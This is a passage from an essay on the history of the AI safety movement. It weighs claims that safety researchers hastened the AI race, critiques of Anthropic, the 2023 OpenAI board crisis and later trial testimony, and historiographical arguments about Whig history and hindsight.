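DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to the first GPT models. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI expected it to need some kind of body and trained virtual characters in simulated worlds. One secretive team, which Ngo's friends nicknamed the "danger team", built a game world where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other.

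This changed after Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, joined from OpenAI in 2019. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby describes how Irving warned his new colleagues that they had fallen behind in a race they hadn't noticed. Irving argued that human writing already contains most of what people learn from living in the world. In 2020 he and a colleague started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title describes the work as improving alignment. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has since said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

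Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. Ngo doubts that they meant it, since alignment researchers at all three companies went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. That inference seems hasty, because a model that learns mostly from human writing, with some reinforcement learning at the end, is quite different from one that learns everything by trial and error. Someone could sincerely think the first kind is safer.

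In its first paper, Anthropic tried to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and presented this as tackling alignment directly. Ngo points out that no such assistant existed yet, so the company had to invent one before it could align it. The result was the forerunner of its commercial model, Claude. In later papers, Anthropic's researchers had AI systems do more of the supervision. The company is now trying to automate alignment research, which worries Ngo because an AI that is good at alignment research will probably be good at building stronger AI.

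He credits the company with holding Claude back until after ChatGPT came out. At least one reader regretted even that delay, because a cautious company might otherwise have had the popular chatbot and the political influence that came with it.

There is also some numerical evidence that safety and capabilities research overlap. A commenter on *What just happened?* reported that about half of the safety benchmarks in one analysis were highly correlated with general capability. A lab that makes its models more capable will therefore look safer on many of these tests. The finding supports the claim that the label "safety research" is often uninformative, though it is not evidence about anyone's motives.

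The best reply to the sequence came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Marks agreed that he was following much the same policy as Christiano, and that he should stop if it had made things worse. But he wanted the benefits counted too. Present models mostly don't do the damage they could. They also write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and AI might easily have developed without this. Marks thought progress on alignment would inevitably make AI more useful and so easier to sell.

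Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected, mostly through luck. He asked Marks to imagine campaigners who foresaw the First World War and took jobs designing more accurate weapons, hoping to spare civilians. Each campaigner might have a good argument for the job, but the group would soon be unable to tell its sincere members from those making excuses. The analogy explains why he distrusts the whole field, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon or piece of research did more harm than good, so Marks's question about benefits remains unanswered.

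### Jumping down the slippery slope

Ngo calls the mistake behind much of this "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that some outcome is inevitable, conclude that it hardly matters whether they contribute to it, and end up hastening it. His main example is an email from Altman to Musk about what became OpenAI. Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not stop AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

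An invented example shows how the reasoning fails. Suppose three labs could each release a powerful chatbot, the first in 2022, the second in 2023 and the third in 2024, and nobody else could until 2027. If the first lab holds back alone, the world gains one year. The other two can each truthfully say that holding back alone would gain nothing. But if all three hold back, the world gains five years. Ngo notes that in the real race, the main rivals who might have released a chatbot first also employed researchers who said they were working for alignment, and those researchers were telling themselves the same thing.

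Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI turned out to be a larger share of OpenAI's donations than the foundation expected. It was 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged, but according to a press report that Ngo cites, OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations, so the grant was more than a fifth of the total.

Safety researchers also had a more technical argument for hurrying. An "overhang" is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could make AI improve suddenly once someone used it. Christiano and others argued that using up these resources early would make later progress more gradual and therefore safer. Ngo complains that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would slow it down later.

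One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Its defenders accept that powerful AI will arrive sooner, but think the most dangerous stage will last longer, which gives people more time to react while they have nearly dangerous models to study. The reader has a point, and Ngo's general remark that early progress leads to more progress doesn't answer it. But another reader thought the dangerous stage was likely to coincide with the fastest growth in spending on chips, in which case the safety researchers used up the overhang at about the worst possible time.

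A historian who says that AI safety was bound to produce this race comes close to Altman's reasoning. If the race would have happened whoever was in charge, it matters little that Amodei scaled up GPT-3 or that Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI, and everyone Ngo wants to hold to account can say that someone else would have done the same. Ngo seems well aware of this, and told Marks that he was writing a history because people who have been around longer remember when "none of this" felt inevitable and it all depended on individual choices.

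The historian's mistake would still be less harmful than Altman's, because Altman's belief helped bring about what he predicted, and nobody writing in 2026 can hasten the launch of ChatGPT. A fatalistic history does harm only if it makes its readers fatalistic about their next decision. Inevitability also excuses less than people suppose. A doctor who shortens the life of a patient with an incurable disease by five years has done something terrible, even though the patient was going to die anyway.

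Ngo disagrees with Hao's claim that the explosive growth of large models could only have started at OpenAI. He argues that computing power was steadily getting cheaper, so somebody would probably have built large language models eventually, but that particular people still affected when it happened and who was in control. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the sequence, interprets him as saying that the community can still correct its mistakes. It quotes his list of the mistakes the community is still making, which includes trusting Anthropic as it once trusted OpenAI.

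### The case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, made a blunter version of the argument in 2025. Ellen argued that Anthropic's founders had behaved as "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI, where they chose to speed up AI and gave poor safety reasons for doing so. Ellen thus disagrees with Anthropic's supporters, who often say that the company put safety first and then drifted under commercial pressure.

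The evidence is these people's own work. In January 2020, Amodei and several colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws", which are formulas for how a model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. By Ellen's count, most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote it. Two future founders were also listed first and second on the paper that introduced GPT-3. Ellen asks why anyone who wanted to stop competitors from racing would publish instructions they could follow.

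The charge about publication has since weakened. Ngo had also written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back the scaling-laws paper. Readers told him that OpenAI had held it back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo withdrew the claim. Ngo and Ellen also differ over Christiano. Ellen includes him in the small group responsible for making ChatGPT possible, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

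Ellen examines two of the reasons the group gave for scaling. One was that somebody else would soon have done it. Ellen doubts this because Google's leaders were slow to invest heavily in language models even after GPT-3. The other was that OpenAI could use a lead over its rivals to make its models safe before releasing them. Ellen replies that the safety work OpenAI did with its lead was fairly superficial, and that any company would have done much of it anyway to please its customers.

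For a better example, Ellen turns to Gebru, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on whether language models can be too big and lost her job at Google over it. Ellen is an insider, yet holds up one of AI safety's fiercest opponents as a model of how a safety researcher should behave. A few of Ngo's readers said something similar, and one admitted having dismissed critics like Gebru, who had understood some things much earlier. Ellen calls the essay a deliberate case for one side, and leaves out most of the good Anthropic may have done.

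### The statement of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the complaint had spread well beyond the forums. In August, Ngo wrote that not one Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to compete at the frontier. Within weeks, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly newsletter, credited this with turning a few open expressions of alarm into a great many.

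On 18 November, ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They say that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself, yet is racing to build it first. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a "rare coalition".

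The signatories are an odd group. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants the world to stop building superintelligent AI, while Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, wants to build it faster. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, Musk's rival to Anthropic. These people can't all believe Ngo's history, and some probably signed because they think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. So the list is good evidence that many people resent the company's safety branding, but much weaker evidence that safety researchers caused the race.

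Irving's signature is more interesting because he did as much as anyone to bring language models to DeepMind. In a passage Ngo quotes, Irving says safety work in the labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thinks the arguments for doing it are often correct, but he "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Amodei announced the change on 30 November, and it bears on the charge whether or not he meant it as an answer. Critics are unlikely to find it enough, because the signatories object to building stronger models, and a company can keep training them without releasing them. Hao reports that Amodei also distinguished between building and releasing models at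 OpenAI, where he argued for scaling language models as fast as possible without releasing them at once.

### Wei Dai's objection

Ngo's story of decline begins with the early rationalist community, which he calls "a beacon of intellectual clarity". He thinks the decline began when funders such as Open Philanthropy preferred prestigious institutions to the people who had first understood the problem. In 2017, for instance, the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million. Ngo now works on agent foundations, the theoretical research that MIRI pioneered, and he admits that this gives him an interest in praising it.

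Wei Dai, a cryptography pioneer who took part in the community's early debates, replied that Ngo was too easy on MIRI. Dai pointed out that for years MIRI had its own plan to build, with a small team that might include only one philosopher, an AI that would improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. More money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that plan. Dai thinks the deeper problem is that people, including the founders, are bad at strategy and philosophy.

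Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's stated plan from about 2013, which he could not remember it clearly retracting until much later. He also cited a former employee who said MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo mainly argued that MIRI's plan would have "failed gracefully", because MIRI intended to work out the theory of intelligent agents first and would never have reached the dangerous part if the theory proved too hard. OpenAI, by contrast, spent huge sums on systems that nobody understood.

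This is a good defence of what MIRI did, since a group that publishes mathematics and never builds an AI does little to start a race, but it is a weaker defence of MIRI's judgement. The plan was safe only if the theory failed completely or succeeded completely, and a small team that believed it was saving the world might have persuaded itself that a partial success was good enough. Ngo said that Dai was probably overstating the case but had touched on something important. Ngo seems to have partly conceded the point in his next post, which describes MIRI as having tried to justify building AGI itself and refers readers to Dai's comment.

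If Dai is right, the people who first warned about AGI also hoped to build it themselves. That brings the insiders' account closer to the outside critics', since Gebru describes the same hope in each new lab. But Gebru thinks nobody should be trying to build AGI, while Dai objects that nobody yet understands enough to build it safely.

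## Two opposite lessons drawn from the OpenAI board crisis

The insiders blame safety researchers for helping OpenAI to grow. In November 2023 a few board members who shared their fears used their legal power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, but he was back within five days. Some critics took this as proof that people who fear AI should never run a company, and others that nobody can restrain an AI company once enough money is at stake.

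### Five days in November

OpenAI had an unusual structure in 2023. The directors of a non-profit controlled the business, and their duty was to the non-profit's mission before any investor. Altman often mentioned this when people asked why they should trust him. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg that June.

Six people sat on the board that autumn. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier in the year and had not been replaced, so a majority took four votes instead of five. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's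 removal for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

On 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed the decision. The next day they announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening.

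Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, had almost no warning of Altman's dismissal. Over the weekend investors and executives pressed for his return, but on Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

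On Tuesday night, OpenAI and Altman agreed that he would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman regained his board seat the following March. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

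### A coup by people afraid of AI

The Daily Beast opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* tells the first story in full. It claims that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI" to punish Altman for developing AI too fast, and that the complaint about his candour was a pretext.

The evidence is mostly about who the directors were. McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and held the board seat that came with its 2017 grant. Sutskever had commissioned and burned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not share human aims. Shear had said he would cut the pace of AI development from a ten to about a two. The Daily Beast also cites Toner's reported remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

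Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, added a comparison with FTX. Roberts noted that two celebrated companies, each run by a man named Sam and linked to effective altruism, had imploded a year apart. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who said that if this was an effective altruist coup, the board had "torched $80B of value". But Roberts was more cautious than the headline. He called the parallel between the two men "a funny coincidence" and thought it hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

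### A safeguard that failed

The second story has the same facts but is sympathetic to the directors. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, said in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, an article from the week of Altman's return. Ord thought the two sides had long been heading for a conflict. He added that if the board had never had real power, it was probably good that everyone now knew.

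People with different worries agreed with him about the safeguard. Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethical AI team, said the crisis showed that tying a business to a non-profit doesn't work and that governments must act. Nicolas Moës, of a Brussels think tank, said that only governments can say no to investors. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley drew the same lesson in *The Economist*, arguing that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

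Critics who think AI safety has come to serve the companies it was meant to restrain often end their history with the board crisis. The safety community had spent years explaining that OpenAI was different because of its board, and the board lost the first time it acted against the company's investors and staff.

### Musk's lawsuit

Much of the best evidence about the crisis came out because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and several people involved in Altman's dismissal testified.

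On 18 May the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but the judge accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, and a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation complained in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) that the whole case had ended on a question of timing.

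Musk announced the next day that he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). In what appears to be the latest public step, the judge appointed a mediator on 1 July for Musk's antitrust claims and everything else that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute* (2026).

The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled anyone. The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath and faced hostile questions. But Musk owns a rival company, xAI, and his lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, so they had good reason to dwell on the accusations.

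### What the directors gave as their grounds

The most important document is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley before the dismissal. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When a lawyer asked what he had wanted the board to do, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the memo by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

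This is hard to reconcile with the idea that candour was a pretext. People invent pretexts for an audience, and Sutskever was trying to ensure that only three colleagues ever saw this memo.

Most of Sutskever's material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman. She had given Sutskever screenshots and accounts of Altman's behaviour, and the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", as Sutskever says in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati complained in her testimony of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Murati was running much of the company's work on new products, so she was unlikely to be part of a plot to stop that work.

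Toner's account has stayed fairly consistent. In a 2024 podcast she said that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had lied to other directors to try to push her out. At the trial she again described a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor", and said that no single act was behind the decision. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered her testimony live, noted that it resembled both the podcast and what Murati had said. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

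People on the other side also denied that the dispute was about safety. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, wrote in an internal memo that the board had not acted over "malfeasance", and the Daily Beast treats this as a sign that the official reason was false. But in the same sentence Lightcap also ruled out the company's safety practices as the cause, and he went on to blame a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Shear, whose fear of AI was supposed to explain his appointment, asked the directors for their reasons before he took the job. He wrote afterwards that they had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety".

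The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive whom it has no obligation to dismiss, so this last finding does not mean that the decision was unreasonable. OpenAI published only the summary, and a company seeking investors would rather attribute a dismissal to a quarrel than to a dangerous product. Still, Lightcap, Shear, Toner and the lawyers all described the same kind of dispute, despite having very different interests.

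### What the directors believed about AI

Several of the directors did fear advanced AI, and this probably influenced them. In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also said she increasingly doubted whether the non-profit was overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Her belief about AI made the complaint about honesty more serious, just as a manager's misreporting is more serious at a hospital than at a bookshop, but the misreporting is the reason to sack the manager in either case.

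Some of the alleged lies were about safety. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati a colleague's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through an internal safety board before release. So the directors' beliefs overlap with their grounds for firing Altman, although accusing someone of lying about a safety check is different from accusing him of building AI too fast.

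The strongest evidence for the first story comes from the weekend after the dismissal. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that its collapse would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and put it more bluntly than that. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no.

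Sutskever also described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board, and he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" than he was, with Toner the most supportive. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. A director who cared only about honest management would probably not have considered giving the company to a rival known for its caution. But the directors had already dismissed Altman and the company was falling apart, so the talks are better evidence of what they would accept than of why they had dismissed him.

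Other details make a conspiracy of believers look unlikely. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. He saw little of Toner or McCauley that year. D'Angelo doesn't fit that theory well either. Press reports linked him to effective altruism too, but his ties were much weaker than Toner's or McCauley's, his company sold access to OpenAI's models, and he kept his seat when Altman returned.

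The directors' fear of AI probably made them less patient with Altman and more willing to risk the company. That supports the claim that their beliefs made it easier for the crisis to happen, which is the second of the four levels of claim. The Daily Beast says in its headline that those beliefs "caused" the crisis, but the evidence for that is poor.

### Why the board lost

The second story is right that people with money at stake opposed the board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in testimony quoted by GeekWire that his company had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI. According to Courthouse News, he tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them founding a competitor or going to Google or xAI. On the Monday, while Altman was still out, Nadella promised in an interview that Microsoft would never let itself be surprised like that again. Many employees also had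 a direct stake, because OpenAI was preparing a share sale that would have let them cash out at a valuation of about $86 billion.

But the directors also handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. It "didn't occur" to him to check Murati's stories with the people they concerned, and he knew of no director who had done so. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. He told the lawyers that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

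His evidence may be biased. He still held a stake in OpenAI, which had become more valuable since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. These interests gave him some reason to criticize the board but none to repeat that he had considered Altman a liar, so that statement is perhaps more reliable than his criticism.

The directors lost support they might have won by not explaining why they removed Sam Altman. Nadella agreed at the trial that a lack of candour would be grounds to fire a chief executive, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. But he said he "never" got a specific answer when he asked for the reason, and he called the attempt "amateur city". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the staff and the public got no specific answer either.

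Not everyone who signed the letter was thinking about money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected even less attention to safety. Her reasoning resembles Altman's old argument for building AGI before Google did. Her testimony also means that the number of signatures overstates how many employees thought the board was wrong about Altman.

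The crisis is a poor test of whether a board can stand up to investors, because the dismissal was rushed and poorly documented. A more careful dismissal might also have failed, given what Microsoft and the staff stood to lose. Ord's wording leaves open whether the board was powerless, since he said only what would follow "if" it had been.

"Capture" is also an odd word for what happened, because a captured board would not have fired Altman. These directors did what safety advocates had hoped a board would do, and other people overpowered them. The word fits the aftermath better, when the company replaced most of the directors with people its investors found reassuring. OpenAI has since changed its legal structure as well. Even so, this would be the capture of one company's board, on which most people in AI safety never had a vote.

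### Altman and Bankman-Fried

Roberts compared FTX with OpenAI and asked what effective altruists had done to each company. Some effective altruists later compared the companies' leaders. In 2024 one argued on the movement's forum that Altman was the second rich, ruthless man to win its trust, after Sam Bankman-Fried, and that the movement should not repeat its mistake of failing to denounce Bankman-Fried. Others replied that Altman looked more like an ordinary hard-nosed tycoon, whom people could deal with as long as they didn't trust him too far.

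But both men said they were working for humanity as a whole and gained credibility from people who took that seriously, and colleagues accused both of deceiving those around them. A lot at each company depended on whether one man was telling the truth. Musk's lawyer began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

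The comparison fails on the most important point, because a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from his customers. The accusations against Altman concern what he told directors and executives, and no court has found that he did anything wrong. FTX also went bankrupt within days of the first serious doubts about it, while OpenAI kept growing. Investors now value OpenAI at many times the $80 billion that Armstrong mourned.

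The comparison of the companies is weaker still, because the effective altruists behaved in opposite ways. They took money from FTX's dishonest founder and lent him their reputation, but at OpenAI two of them voted to dismiss a chief executive they believed was dishonest. Critics who use both cases against the movement are blaming it for trusting one founder too much and another too little. Both complaints could be fair if effective altruists are bad judges of character or bad at running things. But that is a different and more ordinary fault than a doctrine that leads people to wreck companies, and two cases are little evidence of it.

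### One event in two histories

The Daily Beast piece, published before Altman returned, held that the "coup d'état was complete" and that the directors had possibly changed the course of AI. Two days later the directors had lost, but the story's supporters needed to change it only slightly, to say that doomsayers had tried to seize a company. The second story, by contrast, could hardly have existed before the Tuesday night. If the talks had broken down again and Altman had gone to Microsoft, Ord would have had to say something different about whether the board could fire him.

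The two histories can share nearly every fact, including that people worried about AI had enough power to start the crisis but too little to win it. They differ on whether the problem was that these people had too much power or too little. If they had too much, companies should keep such people off their boards, and if they had too little, someone outside the company should have powers that no investor can take away. Choosing between the two histories requires a view on how dangerous OpenAI's work was, which the events of those five days don't settle.

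Both histories also assume that the fight was about AI safety. The sworn testimony mostly describes four people who had stopped believing what a fifth told them, which could have happened at any company. A critic who wants to use the crisis as evidence about the whole movement therefore needs further evidence. The first history would need examples of other organisations where directors with these beliefs did similar damage, and the second would need an example of a board that investigated properly, explained itself and still lost.

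## The charge that these accounts are Whig history reversed

The two histories of the OpenAI board crisis share nearly all their facts but draw opposite lessons. Historians faced this problem long before anyone worried about AI, and their work supports a serious charge against the histories of decline. The charge is that a critic starts from a disaster, looks back for whatever resembles it, and presents the resemblance as a cause. Every fact may be right, but facts chosen to fit a verdict will support it whether or not it is true.

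### What Butterfield objected to

In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) criticises historians who tended to side with Protestants and with the Whigs, the English party that favoured Parliament over the Crown. His main example is religious liberty. A historian who values it looks back for the people who helped bring it about, finds Martin Luther defying the Pope, and draws a line from Luther through generations of Whigs to the present. Butterfield calls this line a "mental trick" that the historian comes to mistake for a line of causation.

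Luther wanted a thoroughly religious society and expected princes to enforce it. He did not want anything like modern toleration, and he drew back from some of his own principles of freedom when he saw where they led. Butterfield thinks that Luther and his Catholic enemies would have been equally horrified by the twentieth century. He attributes liberty largely to a stalemate between two intolerant religions. Each claimed the whole of society, neither could get rid of the other, and people had to find some way of living with both.

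The error arises when historians abridge. They can't record everything, so they need some rule for what to leave out. The Whig rule is that an event matters if it helped to produce the present. This rule is convenient, but it makes the argument circular, because the historian leaves out whatever doesn't fit as unimportant and then finds that everything left points the same way. Butterfield thought that specialists mostly avoid the error when they study their own period in detail, and make it when they summarise. Most histories of AI safety are articles, blog posts or single chapters that cover twenty years or more, so they consist almost entirely of summary.

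Butterfield also describes how the Whig historian uses the words "but for" as a trick to turn Luther's influence on religious liberty into Luther's achievement. It may be true that but for Luther, religious liberty would not have come about as it did. But a great deal of modern America would not exist but for Columbus, and nobody holds him responsible for it. Butterfield thinks nobody could work out Luther's share, any more than a tailor could say how much of a suit's price is due to steam power, how much to spinning machines and how much to the weavers.

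A history can commit the Whig fallacy without being cheerful. Butterfield says the fallacy is "not merely the property of whigs" but an unexamined habit that any historian may fall into. Historians liked to exaggerate the importance of the Reformation, he wrote, "even when it is not entirely complimentary to the Protestants". One of them claimed that without Luther there would have been no Louis XIV, and others traced capitalism to Calvinist theology. The Whig historian asks whom we should thank for our liberty when he should ask how it arose. A critic who asks whom we should blame for the AI race makes the same mistake.

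Histories of modern Britain have drawn a similar criticism. David Edgerton, a historian of science and technology, has long argued against what he calls "declinism", the habit of taking Britain's economic decline for granted and searching the past for the national failings that must have caused it. Declinists often blamed a governing class that neglected science and industry, but Edgerton showed that the British state spent heavily on research and advanced weapons during the decades they were describing.

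### Two histories of the Dust Bowl

In the 1930s, drought and enormous dust storms struck the southern Great Plains of the United States. Paul Bonnifield and Donald Worster each published a history of the disaster in 1979, under nearly the same title. Cronon (1992), in *A Place for Stories*, points out that the two historians had read many of the same documents and agreed on most of the facts. Bonnifield wrote about a natural disaster and the tough, resourceful people who stayed and overcame it, while Worster described farmers in the grip of capitalism who ploughed up a fragile grassland and brought the disaster on themselves.

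To see what the facts would look like without a story, Cronon wrote a bare list of events on the Plains over five centuries: people arrived with horses, the bison disappeared, settlers ploughed the grass, a drought came and went. The list reads like a child's awkward attempt at a story. Even so, he found that he had introduced several small stories by deciding which events were important. A complete list would have given a morning's milking in 1897 as much space as the end of the bison herds.

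Cronon says that historians of the Plains have mostly used either progressive plots, in which things end better than they began, or tragic, "declensionist" ones, in which they end worse. The moral of a story, he says, depends on where it ends. The old frontier story started with a wilderness and finished with farms and democracy. Cronon says that Worster "inverts the prophecy of progress" in that story by starting with a beautiful grassland and finishing with a wasteland.

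Retelling a story of progress as one of decline can leave the same things out. Worster and the frontier writers disagreed about whether white settlement was good, but all of them started the main story with it and gave the Indians a few pages at most. Richard White's history of the Pawnees ends about where the others begin, with the Pawnees leaving their homeland. Plenty Coups, a Crow chief, ended his life story when the buffalo went away, saying "After this nothing happened," though the Crow went on living on their reservation.

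Histories of AI safety have the same weakness. A critic who reverses the judgment of a proud insider's history usually still writes about the same people. A story that runs from Yudkowsky's institute in 2000 to the trillion-dollar labs gives little space to people who spent those years studying biased or faulty systems, whether the writer thinks the institute saved the world or doomed it.

Cronon admits that all this made him uneasy about his own profession, but he doesn't conclude that historians should give up telling stories or that any story is as good as another. The charge against the critics can't just be that they tell stories with endings, because everyone who writes history does that.

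### Knowing how it ends

In *Foregone Conclusions* (1994), a book about how novelists and historians write about the Holocaust, the literary critic Michael André Bernstein named a common abuse of hindsight "backshadowing". He defined it as using our knowledge of an outcome to judge people, in words Swanson quotes from the book, "as though they should have known what was to come". His first example is a biography of Franz Kafka, which mentions the birth of Kafka's sister and adds that a sickly boy had been born earlier that year in the Austrian town of Braunau. The boy was Hitler, and although nobody in the Kafka household could have known that his birth mattered, the reader starts to see them as failing to notice something.

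Michael Ignatieff, reviewing Bernstein's book in The New Republic, shows how reasonable people could misread the signs. Many French Jews remembered the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted a Jewish officer on false evidence, and concluded that their community had already survived the worst. He also finds a contradiction in histories that call the Holocaust both unimaginable and inevitable. If nobody could have imagined it, the people who failed to foresee it were not deluded.

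FTX is a trivial event by comparison, but writers about it sometimes fall into the same contradiction. Torres was "not surprised" that longtermism had led to fraud, but also wrote that critics had expected some serious harm, though not this particular one. Both statements can be true if "not surprised" means only that Torres already had a low opinion of longtermism. But neither is a reason to think MacAskill should have suspected that the student he had lunch with in 2012 was a criminal. A writer who moves straight from that lunch to the bankruptcy encourages readers to think he should have.

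As a remedy, Bernstein recommends what Gary Saul Morson, a scholar of Russian literature, called "sideshadowing". The author shows what else could have happened at each point, instead of foreshadowing a known future. Gibson (2021), in *In the Sideshadows*, quotes Morson's description of a "middle realm of real possibilities", between what happened and what never could have. Gibson's example is a pandemic forecast from the summer of 2021, when one group of modellers predicted that American infections would level off at about 300,000 a day, but said the number could be about ten times smaller if everyone wore a mask. The modellers knew that universal masking was unlikely, but it was possible, and a history that mentions only the 300,000 makes the summer look more fixed than it was.

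A history of the OpenAI crisis written this way would give some space to the proposed merger with Anthropic, which was a possible outcome for a few hours. Most accounts treat the proposal as a curiosity because it collapsed almost at once.

Sideshadowing doesn't always help the accused. Morson's favourite case is *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which several sons wish their father dead and one of them kills him. He argues that the murder might easily have happened another way, because the wishes had filled the "field of possibilities" with crime. A critic could likewise say that if Bankman-Fried had stayed at Jane Street, some other effective altruist donor would have gone wrong, because the movement's habits made that likely. Showing the paths not taken is the right way to test this claim about a standing tendency, and the critic has a case if most of the nearby paths also end badly.

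#### The experiments

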